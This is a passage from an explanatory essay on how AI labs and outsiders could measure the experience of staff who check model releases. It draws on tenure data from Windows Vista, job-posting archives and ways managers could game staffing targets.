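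Nagappan and colleagues also counted how many Vista engineers had worked on earlier versions. Only 33% had written code that went into Windows XP or Windows Server 2003, though 61% had a manager who had. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary from an earlier version. Two of them had changed the same binary for Windows Server 2003, and 15 others had contributed elsewhere to earlier versions. A lab could similarly count how many of the people testing a new model also tested the previous one. In the example of the misread hacking tests, that count would have been more informative than the engineer's ten years in security.

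### What outsiders can see

Labs publish far more about output than about the people who check it. Anthropic's prospectus gives its headcount, and the 2026 study of its employment separates technical from other staff. According to Mint, the prospectus also reports revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. These figures and the 45-fold rise in code per engineer describe how much more work each person does. Outsiders don't have the review hours they would need to work out how much of that work anyone checks.

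No AI lab appears to have published its median tenure, newcomers per veteran, time to independent work, review hours, veteran approvals, or exits by tenure and role. Labs have some good reasons to withhold these figures. Rivals could use a list of scarce roles to decide whom to recruit, and an exit rate for a group of four could identify a person. A lab could avoid both problems by showing the figures only to outside reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

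Public profiles allow a rough estimate of tenure, and of exits if someone collects them repeatedly, but a job title seldom shows whether its holder approves releases. Epoch AI maintains a company database, from which readers can calculate growth and then estimate tenure with the earlier formula. It also maintains a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both the database and the archive were up to date in late November 2026.

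Job postings are harder to interpret because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. They found 21 openings for chip development at OpenAI, which made up 3% of its listings, so the company had roughly 700 openings in early March 2026. It reportedly planned to add about 3,500 people that year, or five for every opening.

Changes in the kinds of staff a lab is looking for may be a more reliable sign than the number of openings. Denain and Hutcheson found that in early March Anthropic was advertising several jobs building training environments, around the time its staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. Comparing the number of those openings with the number for vetting environments might have given an early warning. With a daily archive, outsiders can also see whether a lab starts asking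 for more experience, or leaves an advertisement for a senior reviewer up for months. An advertisement that stays up that long may mean that the lab can't find anyone, or that it keeps the advertisement up permanently in case somebody good applies.

### When a measure becomes a target

Managers whose bonuses depend on a staffing measure have a reason to change how they work, unlike the Vista engineers, who did not know that anyone was measuring them. In the hypothetical team that doubled to 24, dismissing the six newest people would raise median tenure from 7 months to 17.5 without giving anyone more experience. A manager could also raise the average by keeping a reviewer who has been there for four years and approves everything. Tenure measures would not distinguish him from a colleague with the same tenure who has stopped two dangerous releases.

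Other targets can be gamed in similar ways. If a veteran has to sign every approval, the busiest veterans may sign work they have not read. If managers must shorten the time newcomers take to work independently, they can let them review alone before they are ready. A target for review hours rewards slow reading. Using several measures makes gaming harder, because certifying newcomers early lowers the number of newcomers per veteran but may also lower the quality of reviews.

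A lab could check its experience figures against performance by occasionally adding a past test run with a known fault to a reviewer's normal work, using a copy that cannot affect a real release. If reviewers with four years at the lab find the fault no more often than recent hires, the lab should stop counting those four years as experience for that task. Reviewers would eventually recognise old cases, so the lab would have to keep adding new ones.
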